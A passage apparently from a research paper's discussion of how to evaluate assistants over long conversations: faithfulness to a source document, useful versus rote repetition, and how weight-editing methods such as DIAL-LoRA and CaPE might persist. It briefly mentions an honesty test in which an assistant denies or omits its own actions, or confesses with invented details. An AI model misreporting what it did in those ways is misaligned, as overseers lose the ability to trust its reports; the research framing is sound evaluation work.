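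The tests also measured how well a concept, trait or value persisted, but a reply can express any of these while inventing facts. The honesty test comes closest to measuring faithfulness, because the judge compared each reply with a record of what the assistant had done. But the judge mainly penalised denial and omission. A faithful assistant must also avoid adding anything to that record, and a full confession with an invented detail could still score well.

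Repetition should be judged differently when the replies come from a document. If a traveller asks about Sunday ferries twice, the second answer should repeat the first, so a count of reused sentences would penalise a correct reply. Human ratings of cooperativeness, like those in the 2023 comparison, would help to distinguish useful repetition from repeating the timetable whatever the question.

DIAL-LoRA was the only model with trained weights in these conversations, and it depended on a line of text that dropped out of its context. Task arithmetic, CaPE and Elastic Weight Removal don't depend on such a line, since the edited weights act on every token. Their effect should therefore last longer than a prompt's, but side effects could also build up, as they do with a constant vector. A test would have to let the edited model continue from its own replies, keep the same document throughout,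 and check every turn for unsupported claims.
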